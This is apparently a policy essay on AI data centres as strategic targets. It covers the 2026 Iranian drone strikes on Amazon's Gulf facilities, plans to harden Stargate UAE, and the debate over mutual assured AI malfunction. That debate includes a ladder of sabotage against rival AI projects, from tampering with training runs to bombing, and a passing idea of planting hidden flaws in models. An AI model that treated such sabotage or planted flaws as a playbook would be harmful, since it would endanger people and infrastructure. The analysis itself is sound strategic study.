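Pairs of conditions that are unique to Cuba are even easier to find than single ones. Any given pair has about a 6 percent chance of occurring together in Cuba and in no other case. There are 28 possible pairs, so on average between one and two would appear to explain the crisis by luck alone.

The table therefore cannot prove that local ability and a public promise caused the crisis. The recordings of 16 October are better evidence, because in them Kennedy refers to his own warning and McNamara to the days left before the missiles are operational. No comparable recording exists of Soviet leaders deciding to tolerate the Jupiters, so explanations of their restraint are partly guesswork.

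The 1962 crisis also influenced the dispute over Cienfuegos in 1970. Kissinger could appeal to the understanding that came out of the 1962 crisis, and both governments knew how badly such a dispute could go. Without that memory, Cienfuegos might have turned out much worse.

Sherwin argues that the period chosen determines how people explain the crisis, and that the usual 13 days are too few. The Jupiters look harmless if the account stops at the Soviet protests of 1959, but in May 1962 resentment of them helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba. By then the Jupiters had been operational for only about two months, whereas Typhon has been in the Philippines for more than two years.

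## AI data centres abroad and the Iranian attacks on them, 2025 to 2026

About 75 percent of the world's advanced AI computing took place in the United States in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). China had 14 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent, which leaves at least 6 percent for all other countries. These shares are based on where the chips are, not who owns them, so an American company's chips in Europe count as European.

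American companies have practical reasons to build data centres abroad. At home they face long waits for grid connections, shortages of equipment and skilled labour, and growing local opposition. Some counties have already suspended new data centres, according to Brookings. In the Carnegie paper's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Before the war with Iran, a large project took about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The Emirati government can tell its state-owned utilities to connect AI projects first.

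### The agreements of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, President Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest outside the United States, with 5 gigawatts of capacity on 10 square miles. Running at full power all year, it would use

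5 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 terawatt-hours

of electricity, about 5 percent of what all the Gulf countries generated in 2023. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, compares the campus's needs to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. American companies will help operate the campus, and its computing power is reserved for the big American cloud companies and other approved providers. The campus is a forward deployment only in a loose sense, because a company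 from the host country is building it, while the United States supplies the chips and has a say in who uses them.

In exchange for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres.

The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi were due to start up in 2026, which could mean roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (Thubron, 2026). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running about that many by December 2025, so the first stage will be large but not unusual. The Commerce Department stressed that the campus could serve nearly half the world's population with little delay, which suggests it is meant more for inference than training, although the same chips can do both.

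The exact location of Stargate UAE was not public until the war. Two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The Iranian coast is about 250 km away across the Gulf.

Saudi Arabia made its own agreement with Trump that month, and its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company called Humain. In the commentary *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, the Iranian news agency Mehr News judges the Saudi plans more ambitious than the Emirati ones but slower to start, and lists Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia as Humain's partners. Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* reports that Amazon was also planning a $5.3 billion data centre hub in the kingdom.

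### Chinese computing in third countries

China has also placed computing in the Gulf. The telecommunications company Huawei runs a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) argues that these data centres became more attractive to Saudi customers when the Biden administration added reviews for foreigners using American clouds. It acknowledges that there was no documented wave of customers switching to Huawei.

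China has few advanced chips to spare for large sites abroad. The Carnegie paper estimates that it made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. A Chinese company that wants the best American chips therefore has good reason to rent them in a third country. American officials have worried about such customers, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models. The Emirati agreement includes similar checks. Rented computing is harder to trace than a building, so it is hard to know how much Chinese companies use abroad. A large Chinese AI data centre close to the United States is still hypothetical.

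### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began their offensive against Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Two were in the UAE and one was in Bahrain.

Amazon first described the disruption as a local power problem, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. It then confirmed that drones had hit both Emirati buildings directly and that another had landed near the one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. At one Emirati site, emergency crews shut off mains power and the backup generators to contain a fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility*.

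Amazon had designed its network to survive the loss of a building, but not an attack on several at once. It groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate "availability zones". If one zone fails, the others take over its work. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the zones in a region are within 100 km of each other, so that data can travel between them quickly. Their separation protects them from the same fire or power cut, but gives little protection against a country whose drones can cross the Gulf.

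In September Amazon announced that some of the damage was beyond recovery. The table combines Amazon's March and September statements, as reported in The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026) and Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

| | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| Zones in the region | three | three |
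| Damage on 1 March | two zones badly impaired, the third strained by extra traffic | one zone impaired |
| Later disruption | all three zones affected by September | again in March, then a second zone in April |
| Position in September | one zone's data beyond recovery, work continuing on the other two | whole region offline, remaining data beyond recovery |
| Next update due | in the coming months | early 2027 |

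In March, Amazon said recovery could take at least a day. Six months later, data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or in the worst-hit Emirati zone was effectively lost.

Most customers lost less than this suggests. After the first strikes, Amazon urged them to move, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the second zone failed. The outages affected some banks but did not spread to the rest of Amazon's network, and the company's share price soon recovered. Gulf laws may have made moving harder for some customers. Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, a Vietnamese summary of American reporting, notes that Gulf states require sensitive data to stay inside their borders. Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs suggests keeping copies of the data outside the region but under Gulf legal control.

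### Iran's reasons, and the threat to Stargate UAE

Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's elite military force, had targeted the Bahrain data centre because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, because they cannot tell from the building whose work is running inside. According to Amazon, the drone in the first Bahrain attack landed near the building, so it may have been meant for something else. The direct hits on two buildings in the UAE are harder to explain as accidents.

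The evidence of intent is stronger for the following month. Around 31 March the Revolutionary Guard named 18 American companies as targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, and accused them of taking part in "terrorist plots". Days later it claimed an attack on an Amazon building in Bahrain. That claim is consistent with the Bahraini interior ministry's report of a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, and with Amazon's loss of its second zone in Bahrain in April.

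In a video circulating online on 3 April, Iran threatened the Stargate UAE data centre. The video zoomed in on a seemingly empty patch of Abu Dhabi on Google Maps, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", and then showed the site in night vision. It also showed photographs of executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Iran made the threat to deter American attacks on its power plants. Ebrahim Zolfaghari, an Iranian military spokesman, promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and technology sites linked to Israel and to American shareholders if the United States attacked the plants.

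Fighting resumed in July, and the United States struck the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. In response, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data centre in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Neither Amazon nor the American or Bahraini authorities confirmed this. Amazon said in September that the damage in Bahrain dated from March and April, according to The National and Reuters. The July strike may never have happened, or it may have hit buildings already out of use.

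Iran seems not to have attacked Stargate UAE. Reuters mentions the threat against it but no damage. In El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive at a state-owned AI company says that work there "never stopped" and that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished.

### Plans to spread out and bury the campus

On 11 September, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the rest of the campus. Four of its six unnamed sources said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase would go ahead at the original site, with some protection against air attack. Officials were considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems. They might also build some sites underground and put the most sensitive data, including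 the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north and north-east.

G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. This is consistent with the sources, who also expected the first phase to continue. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) overstates the evidence by treating the redesign as a definite retreat. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to being final or what it would cost.

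Dispersal would force an attacker to hit many sites instead of one, but each site would need its own defences and cooling. Brookings warns that hardening may not stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. Burying military data in the mountains might also strengthen Mehr News's argument that a data centre serving both the economy and the armed forces loses its civilian immunity.

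War also changes the economics. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Their model gave an Emirati data centre a 3.5 percent advantage over an American one before the war. They then tested two scenarios:

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 12 months |
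| Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Yearly war insurance, as share of investment | 0.5 percent | 1 percent |
| Emirati returns compared with American ones | 1.7 percent lower | 7.8 percent lower |

The paper describes these estimates as highly uncertain. The war has lasted longer than the short scenario assumes, but Stargate UAE has apparently avoided the delay that causes most of the damage in the model. Investors have not withdrawn either. On 2 November OpenAI, G42 and the Emirati state oil company announced a new partnership to use AI in oil production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

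### Targets in the war, but not its cause

The attacks show that a state at war will strike an American company's data centres in a third country, and that it can disable them for months with drones. They do not show that building the data centres helped cause the war. Iran struck them only after the United States and Israel had attacked it, and it also struck other targets in the Gulf, including an Emirati aluminium company and QatarEnergy. In April it demanded that the United States spare Iran's power plants, not that the UAE stop building Stargate.

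Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts much of the blame on Washington, accusing it of making investment in the data centres a "loyalty test" and then using them for military purposes. If this is right, it helps explain why Iran chose these targets once the fighting had started, but not why the fighting started.

The Amazon buildings are also poor evidence about strategic AI capability, because they ran ordinary cloud services for banks, businesses and governments. Iran said it was retaliating for attacks and for help to the American military. It did not say it feared an American breakthrough in AI, the usual motive in theories of attacks on AI projects. The United States was also already bombing Iran, so the episode cannot show how it would respond to a similar strike in peacetime.

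### The risks of building abroad, and the case for it

Physical attack is only one of four risks that Brookings identifies in its study, which has funding from Google's charitable arm:

- Spies, criminals or insiders might steal chips or model weights, sabotage the equipment, or secretly gain access to the systems.
- The host country's laws might compel a company to hand over data or change how it operates.
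- The United States might come to depend on foreign sites that would be slow and costly to replace, which would give the host leverage in a dispute.
- An enemy might damage the site, and no agreement with the host can guarantee its safety.

Brookings wants the US government to decide which kinds of AI work can go to which countries, and on what terms. It does not conclude that all American AI facilities should stay at home. This is sensible, because the four risks call for different precautions. If a data centre that answers users' questions is knocked out, the work can move to another region, as it did for most of Amazon's customers. A site that is training a new model would be harder to replace, and it would still be subject to the host country's laws even if it were moved inside a mountain.

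The strongest case for building in the Gulf comes from a War on the Rocks article written before the war. It calls data centres the new military bases because they tie a partner to American technology and keep Chinese suppliers out. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and gained a seat on its board, and G42 began to cut its ties with Huawei. The United States can attach conditions to its chips and cloud services, and can withdraw access if the host breaks the rules. But this influence is fragile, according to the article, because a major outage would damage the host's trust and help China.

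The war tested that claim, and the partnership survived. After the attacks, the UAE made plans to protect its American data centres and signed new agreements with OpenAI. But this may reflect the UAE's dependence more than its loyalty. Natasha Ahmed of the Atlantic Council, quoted in Tiền Phong, points out that the Gulf states can hardly loosen their ties to Washington while their computing runs mainly on American technology.

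The dependence could also run the other way. Brookings warns that if training sites become concentrated abroad, the United States may have to take on new commitments to defend them. Such commitments could be part of the attraction for a host, as they were for Turkey when it accepted the Jupiters. They would also be a burden on the United States that comparisons of electricity prices and construction speed leave out.

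The Carnegie paper accepts much of the case for building abroad but not the emphasis on the Gulf. It recommends spreading data centres among democratic allies such as Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries, which could share the demand for power and are less likely to be attacked. Most of them build more slowly than the UAE, which is a serious drawback for companies that lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a year's delay. The strikes of 2026 have reduced the Gulf's advantage without clearly ending it.

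## Whether states would threaten or attack a rival's AI projects

In the war of 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that a strike on 11 March hit a data centre in Tehran that held payroll records of the Revolutionary Guard. These states were already fighting, but since 2025 researchers have debated whether fear of a rival's AI could by itself lead a state to attack. They call this a preventive attack because it would aim to stop the rival from gaining a future advantage, rather than to stop an imminent attack.

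The advantage in this argument would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, or from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of them. The argument is mostly about the United States and China, and about facilities in their own territory.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known theory is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, under which any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage the attempt. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower would have brought about its own ruin by launching a nuclear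 attack.

The theory assumes that a large lead in AI would threaten every other state, whether or not the leader kept control of its system. A leader that kept control might find its rivals' nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or build missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. The paper compares a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If the leader lost control, the AI would be the danger. Rivals would therefore fear for their survival and act before they knew whether the leader could keep control.

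They might not have long to wait, because a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did the research themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies only sped up progress tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

The paper arranges the rivals' options as a ladder, from least to most severe:

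1. Spies collect information about the project from its staff's devices and messages.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training, so that the finished model disappoints. The paper's precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or the power plants nearby.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or their power supply.
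5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, and the conflict widens.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because hacking is easier and less provocative. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might mistake sabotage for bad luck. This helps the saboteur but is a problem for a theory of deterrence, because a government that never notices the sabotage has no reason to give up its project. The attacker therefore has to reveal itself eventually.

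The developer could try to protect the project by building the data centre underground. According to the paper, this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would be difficult to cool and even harder to expand, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Insiders and hackers could still reach it after it was finished.

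Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in a state of MAIM, but that governments must work to keep it stable. In their view, each government should make clear which steps it is ready to take, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Governments should allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from data centres serving consumers. And they should put large AI data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger a city.

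The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had suggested a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also use the theory to argue against such a crash programme. They say that satellites would easily spot a compound for it in the American desert and that China would not remain passive while it was built.

The paper's own historical examples give the theory less support. It mentions that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both became nuclear powers. These cases show that leaders will consider a preventive attack when a rival is close to a decisive weapon, but may decide to live with the weapon even when the rival is much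 weaker.

### The beliefs that make an attack likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash of the American research organisation RAND, sets out the variables that raise or lower the risk of attack and applies them to the development of AGI. It does not assume that states would attack. Its main conclusion, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, is that the danger is greatest when leaders foresee a major loss of relative power that would expose their country to a hostile rival, and when they think force would be a cost-effective way to prevent it.

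To reach that conclusion, leaders must believe that AGI will greatly change the balance of power, that they will end up on the losing side, and that the winner will use its advantage against them. They must also believe that an attack would do more than postpone the problem, and that they could bear the retaliation. An attack becomes less attractive if they doubt any of these things.

A rough inequality shows how the beliefs interact. Suppose that *L* is the loss leaders expect if the rival succeeds, *q* is the amount by which an attack would reduce the probability of that loss, and *C* is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile if

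*q* × *L* > *C*

Leaders who thought the loss would be ten times as bad as the consequences of attacking would see a case for attacking if it reduced the probability of the loss by more than 10 percentage points. Their decision therefore depends heavily on what they believe about AGI. A government will not risk a war over a technology it expects to be useful but ordinary, though it might accept a plan that would probably fail if it expected to lose its independence otherwise.

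The inequality applies to the leader as well as the laggard. MAIM is mostly about a state that has fallen behind and fears domination. Import AI draws the opposite lesson from the RAND work, that a state is more likely to attack if it is ahead and believes the technology is immensely powerful. Either could attack, since a leader can fear losing its position as much as a laggard fears never catching up.

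A little experimental evidence supports the importance of beliefs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants discuss how to respond to an acute crisis for American security with a simulated national security adviser. In the "Two Moonshots" scenario, participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. This fits Burdette and Demelash's framework, but the exercise was designed to study American choices, so it cannot show what the Chinese leadership believes. People also take risks in an exercise that they might not take in office.

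### The proposal to study strikes on Chinese data centres

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report's summary makes nine recommendations. Three are to rehearse a possible American intervention against a Chinese AGI project, including its timing and methods, to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to create diplomatic channels with China. The summary does not mention military strikes.

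According to press accounts of the full report, Stokes wants Washington to consider the whole range of measures, from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and bombing, in case a surprise breakthrough puts China ahead. The bombing could come before or after China had AGI. The accounts quote him as writing that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions" but that bombing them would "cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

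William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, called striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". He warned that such strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the proposal as widely criticised. The entry's title overstates the proposal, because Stokes recommended preparing for a decision about strikes, not carrying them out.

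Hartung's objection is a strong argument against carrying out a strike but a weaker one against planning for it, because a government that has thought about the risks beforehand may be less likely to attack in a panic. But public planning gives Chinese officials who read that Washington is considering strikes on their data centres a reason to hide or protect them, and perhaps to prepare strikes of their own.

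Stokes's summary also contains a good argument against attacking. It says that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. If this is right, *L* is smaller than MAIM assumes, and Washington would have time to respond in other ways. The summary adds that the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor observable, which would make it very hard to time a strike.

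### What would have to be true for MAIM to work

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the earlier ones are true. He uses the case of an American lead and a Chinese attack, though he notes that the roles could be reversed. He adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

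| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence | about 70 percent | automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one | even superintelligence might not disable every Chinese nuclear weapon |
| China would then attack, delaying American AI by at least six months | about 60 percent | it could not trust the United States to leave it alone afterwards | it would fear retaliation, or hope to catch up by stealing the model |
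| The United States would back down rather than risk a world war | about 60 percent | the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Washington might think China was bluffing, or carry on at protected sites |

Multiplying the estimates gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

as the chance that MAIM would slow the development of AI by at least six months. The result is sensitive to small changes. It falls to 15 percent if each estimate is ten points lower and rises to 39 percent if each is ten points higher. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, but he also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

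His figures also give the probability of a much worse outcome. The chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States refuses to back down is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 17 percent

If Delaney's estimates are right, MAIM is only moderately more likely to restrain the United States than to produce a confrontation in which neither side gives way. The exact number deserves little weight.

Trust is the hardest problem in Delaney's account. The United States could promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, but once it had an overwhelming advantage, nobody could hold it to the promise. Delaney suggests that it might train its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a model without this rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on its own power. China would also have to be convinced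 that the models really had the rule.

China would also have no clear point at which to act, because the United States could add computing power and lengthen its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney answers that uncertain limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and it is probably more careful as a result. China could also begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show the United States where the limits were and leave time to negotiate. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which governments already suffer from one another without going to war, but much less plausible for missiles, since no nuclear power has bombed another's civilian AI projects and nobody knows what the response would be.

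### Whether an attack could find and stop the project

The largest training runs now use many chips in a few places, which Delaney thinks makes them relatively easy to sabotage. But he also considers that the United States might continue in hardened underground sites, or through distributed training, which divides the work of building one model among many separate data centres. Destroying one building would then slow the project without ending it. Delaney argues that the change would still take time and money, which might give China a chance to catch up. China might also plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, to stop the American military from trusting them.

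Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, thinks there are already too many targets. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he repeats an objection he made earlier with two colleagues, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney mentions that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. The damage would extend far beyond AI, so China could hardly present the explosions as a limited response to an AI project.

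Progress could also come from a discovery that needs little new hardware, in which case a rival would see no unusual construction or electricity use. Delaney considers such a sudden jump unlikely because progress has been fairly steady. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI may one day need less computing or less centralised sites. They suggest that AI systems could then inspect projects on site without revealing the projects' secrets. No government has yet agreed to such inspections.

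An attack on a data centre can destroy much of the work on a model if it comes before the training run ends. After that, the owner can copy the model weights to other sites, and the attacker has to destroy enough computing to stop the owner from using the model at scale. A state considering an attack therefore has a reason to strike early, when it has the least evidence that the model will be dangerous.

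### Restraint and resilience as an alternative

Mazarr mainly objects that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, nuclear peace came from each side's ability to retaliate after any attack, which made attacking first pointless. Under MAIM, each side would instead keep a first attack ready. Because nobody can tell when a rival's AI becomes dangerous, both would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a mistake could start a war. The threat of attack might also speed up the race, since a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack.

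He proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on Chinese progress and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make its data centres and the rest of society harder to cripple by dispersing, hiding, defending and duplicating important facilities and by preparing people to cope with disruption.

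Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reach a similar position at RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and learn to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can come through the arrival of AGI safely without having to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr bases his proposal on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Neither country would then face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. He reports that so far neither government behaves as if such a moment were close. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a long competition over uses of AI as well as over the most capable models.

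Slow progress may be less calming than Mazarr hopes. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), sees the main danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments are most likely to misjudge each other. She argues that faster development could make the situation more stable by shortening that period. Both think uncertainty could cause a war, but Mazarr would manage it with better intelligence and promises, while Kreps would try to get through it sooner. Her approach looks riskier, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect a sudden acceleration by one side to provoke an attack.

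Mazarr's own measures could also alarm a rival. A country may bury and disperse its data centres only to survive an attack, but it would also do so if it planned to race ahead and ignore threats. Promises of restraint might ease the suspicion. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which the two governments could use to exchange such promises.

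### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The argument over targets is the easiest to settle. Mazarr counts hundreds, while Delaney thinks the computing that matters is still very centralised. Both could be right, since a country may have hundreds of data centres but train its most advanced models in only a few. The main question is how much of that training a handful of strikes would stop, and for how long. A survey of the sites and published trials of distributed training at full scale would largely answer it, though the answer could change within a few years as companies build more data centres.

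How quickly a lead in AI grows is also a question of fact. If automated research works as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, the gap between the best American and Chinese models should widen as the leading companies hand more of their research to AI. If Mazarr is right, the gap should change slowly and differ by field. Even a wide gap on tests would not show that a state had turned its AI into power, as Stokes says it must. One could judge that only from changes in the economy or in weapons.

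An intelligence agency could test how well it understands a rival's progress by recording what it expects the rival's next models to do, then comparing the forecast with the models when they appear. Repeated errors would support Mazarr's view that intelligence is too poor to justify an attack. The public would probably never see the results, and companies may keep their most capable systems to themselves.

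It is much harder to learn what Chinese leaders would do if they thought they were about to lose, or whether an American president would back down after an attack. Exercises and official statements are weak evidence, because leaders have reason to sound determined and may not know what they would do until the crisis comes.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that grows out of MAIM, a joint slowdown agreed with China, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not stop. Which one people prefer depends partly on the odds of making superintelligence safe, which more time might improve. It also depends on how bad they think a nuclear war would be and how much they mind sharing the future with the Chinese government.

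These judgements lead to opposite advice about how to build data centres. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM should want remote sites without the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor the work and stop it without bombing. Those who would rather let the United States race should want hardened sites and distributed training. Mazarr also recommends protection and dispersal, but he hopes to discourage attacks rather than win a race.

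## Which features of 1962 would hold for AI facilities near a rival

Suppose that a great power owned a 1-gigawatt AI cluster in a third country, within 200 km of its rival's border. The United States could own one near Hanoi, or China could own one near Monterrey in northern Mexico. Neither host has a defence treaty with the owner. The size is realistic, since the first phase of Stargate UAE has the same capacity. At the ratio of chips to power expected there, the cluster would hold about 500,000 chips.

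Any danger this cluster shares with an identical one on the owner's own soil, 10,000 km from the rival, comes from the AI. Location explains only the difference in danger between them.

### What nearness adds to a data centre

Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 km per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The one-way delays are therefore

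200 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 1 millisecond

10,000 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 50 milliseconds

Real delays are somewhat longer, because cables rarely run straight and each connection along the route adds a fixed delay of its own.

Placing a cluster closer to a rival does not help with training. The chips in a cluster exchange updates several times a second, so only the distances between them matter. With the same equipment and power supply, a cluster near Hanoi would train a model no faster than one in Texas.

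Distance from home matters if the owner splits one training run between the foreign site and others. Each site then trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their results. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster that does this across neighbouring buildings. The chips that share one copy of the model are kept in the same building because data must pass between them with less delay than between copies.

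The maximum distance between buildings is less certain. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 km of fibre, is technically feasible. But *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), which simulates training at two data centres up to 1,000 km apart, finds that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can leave chips idle for a significant part of the time. Both findings can be true, because the time lost depends on how often the sites must wait for each other. A single 50-millisecond wait adds little to a training step of several seconds, but a thousand in sequence would add 50 seconds. In either case, the foreign site gains nothing from being close to the rival, and its distance from home is a disadvantage.

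Running a finished AI model near a rival brings very little advantage. If the model takes five seconds to write an answer, a user in the rival's country would wait about a tenth of a second (2 percent) longer for a reply from 10,000 km away than for one from 200 km away. A military planner or a hacker would hardly notice the difference. In 1962, launching from nearby would have saved an attacker at least ten minutes, about 12,000 times the 49 milliseconds that a nearby AI facility saves in each direction. It would also have let the R-12 missile hit targets that it could not reach from Soviet soil.

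But being near the rival makes the cluster much easier to attack. By the rule of thumb used for the Jupiter, a ballistic missile would travel 200 km in four to five minutes. A propeller-driven drone flying at 180 km an hour would take a little over an hour, and Iran used drones to hit Amazon's buildings over roughly comparable distances. If the cluster were in its owner's homeland instead, the rival would need intercontinental missiles, long-range bombers, or ships and submarines near the owner's coast to bomb it. The rival would also be attacking the homeland of a nuclear power, which might mistake an incoming ICBM for the start of a nuclear war.

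The Jupiters in Turkey were also exposed to attack, but they could destroy Moscow within 15 minutes. Putting a training cluster near a rival's border exposes it to attack while giving its owner almost no new ability to threaten the rival.

The exposure also puts a different kind of pressure on the owner. A Jupiter crew that expected an attack had a reason to fire first. The owner of a threatened cluster can copy the model instead. The largest models have about a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits, and a line carrying 100 gigabits per second could move it in

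16,000 ÷ 100 = 160 seconds

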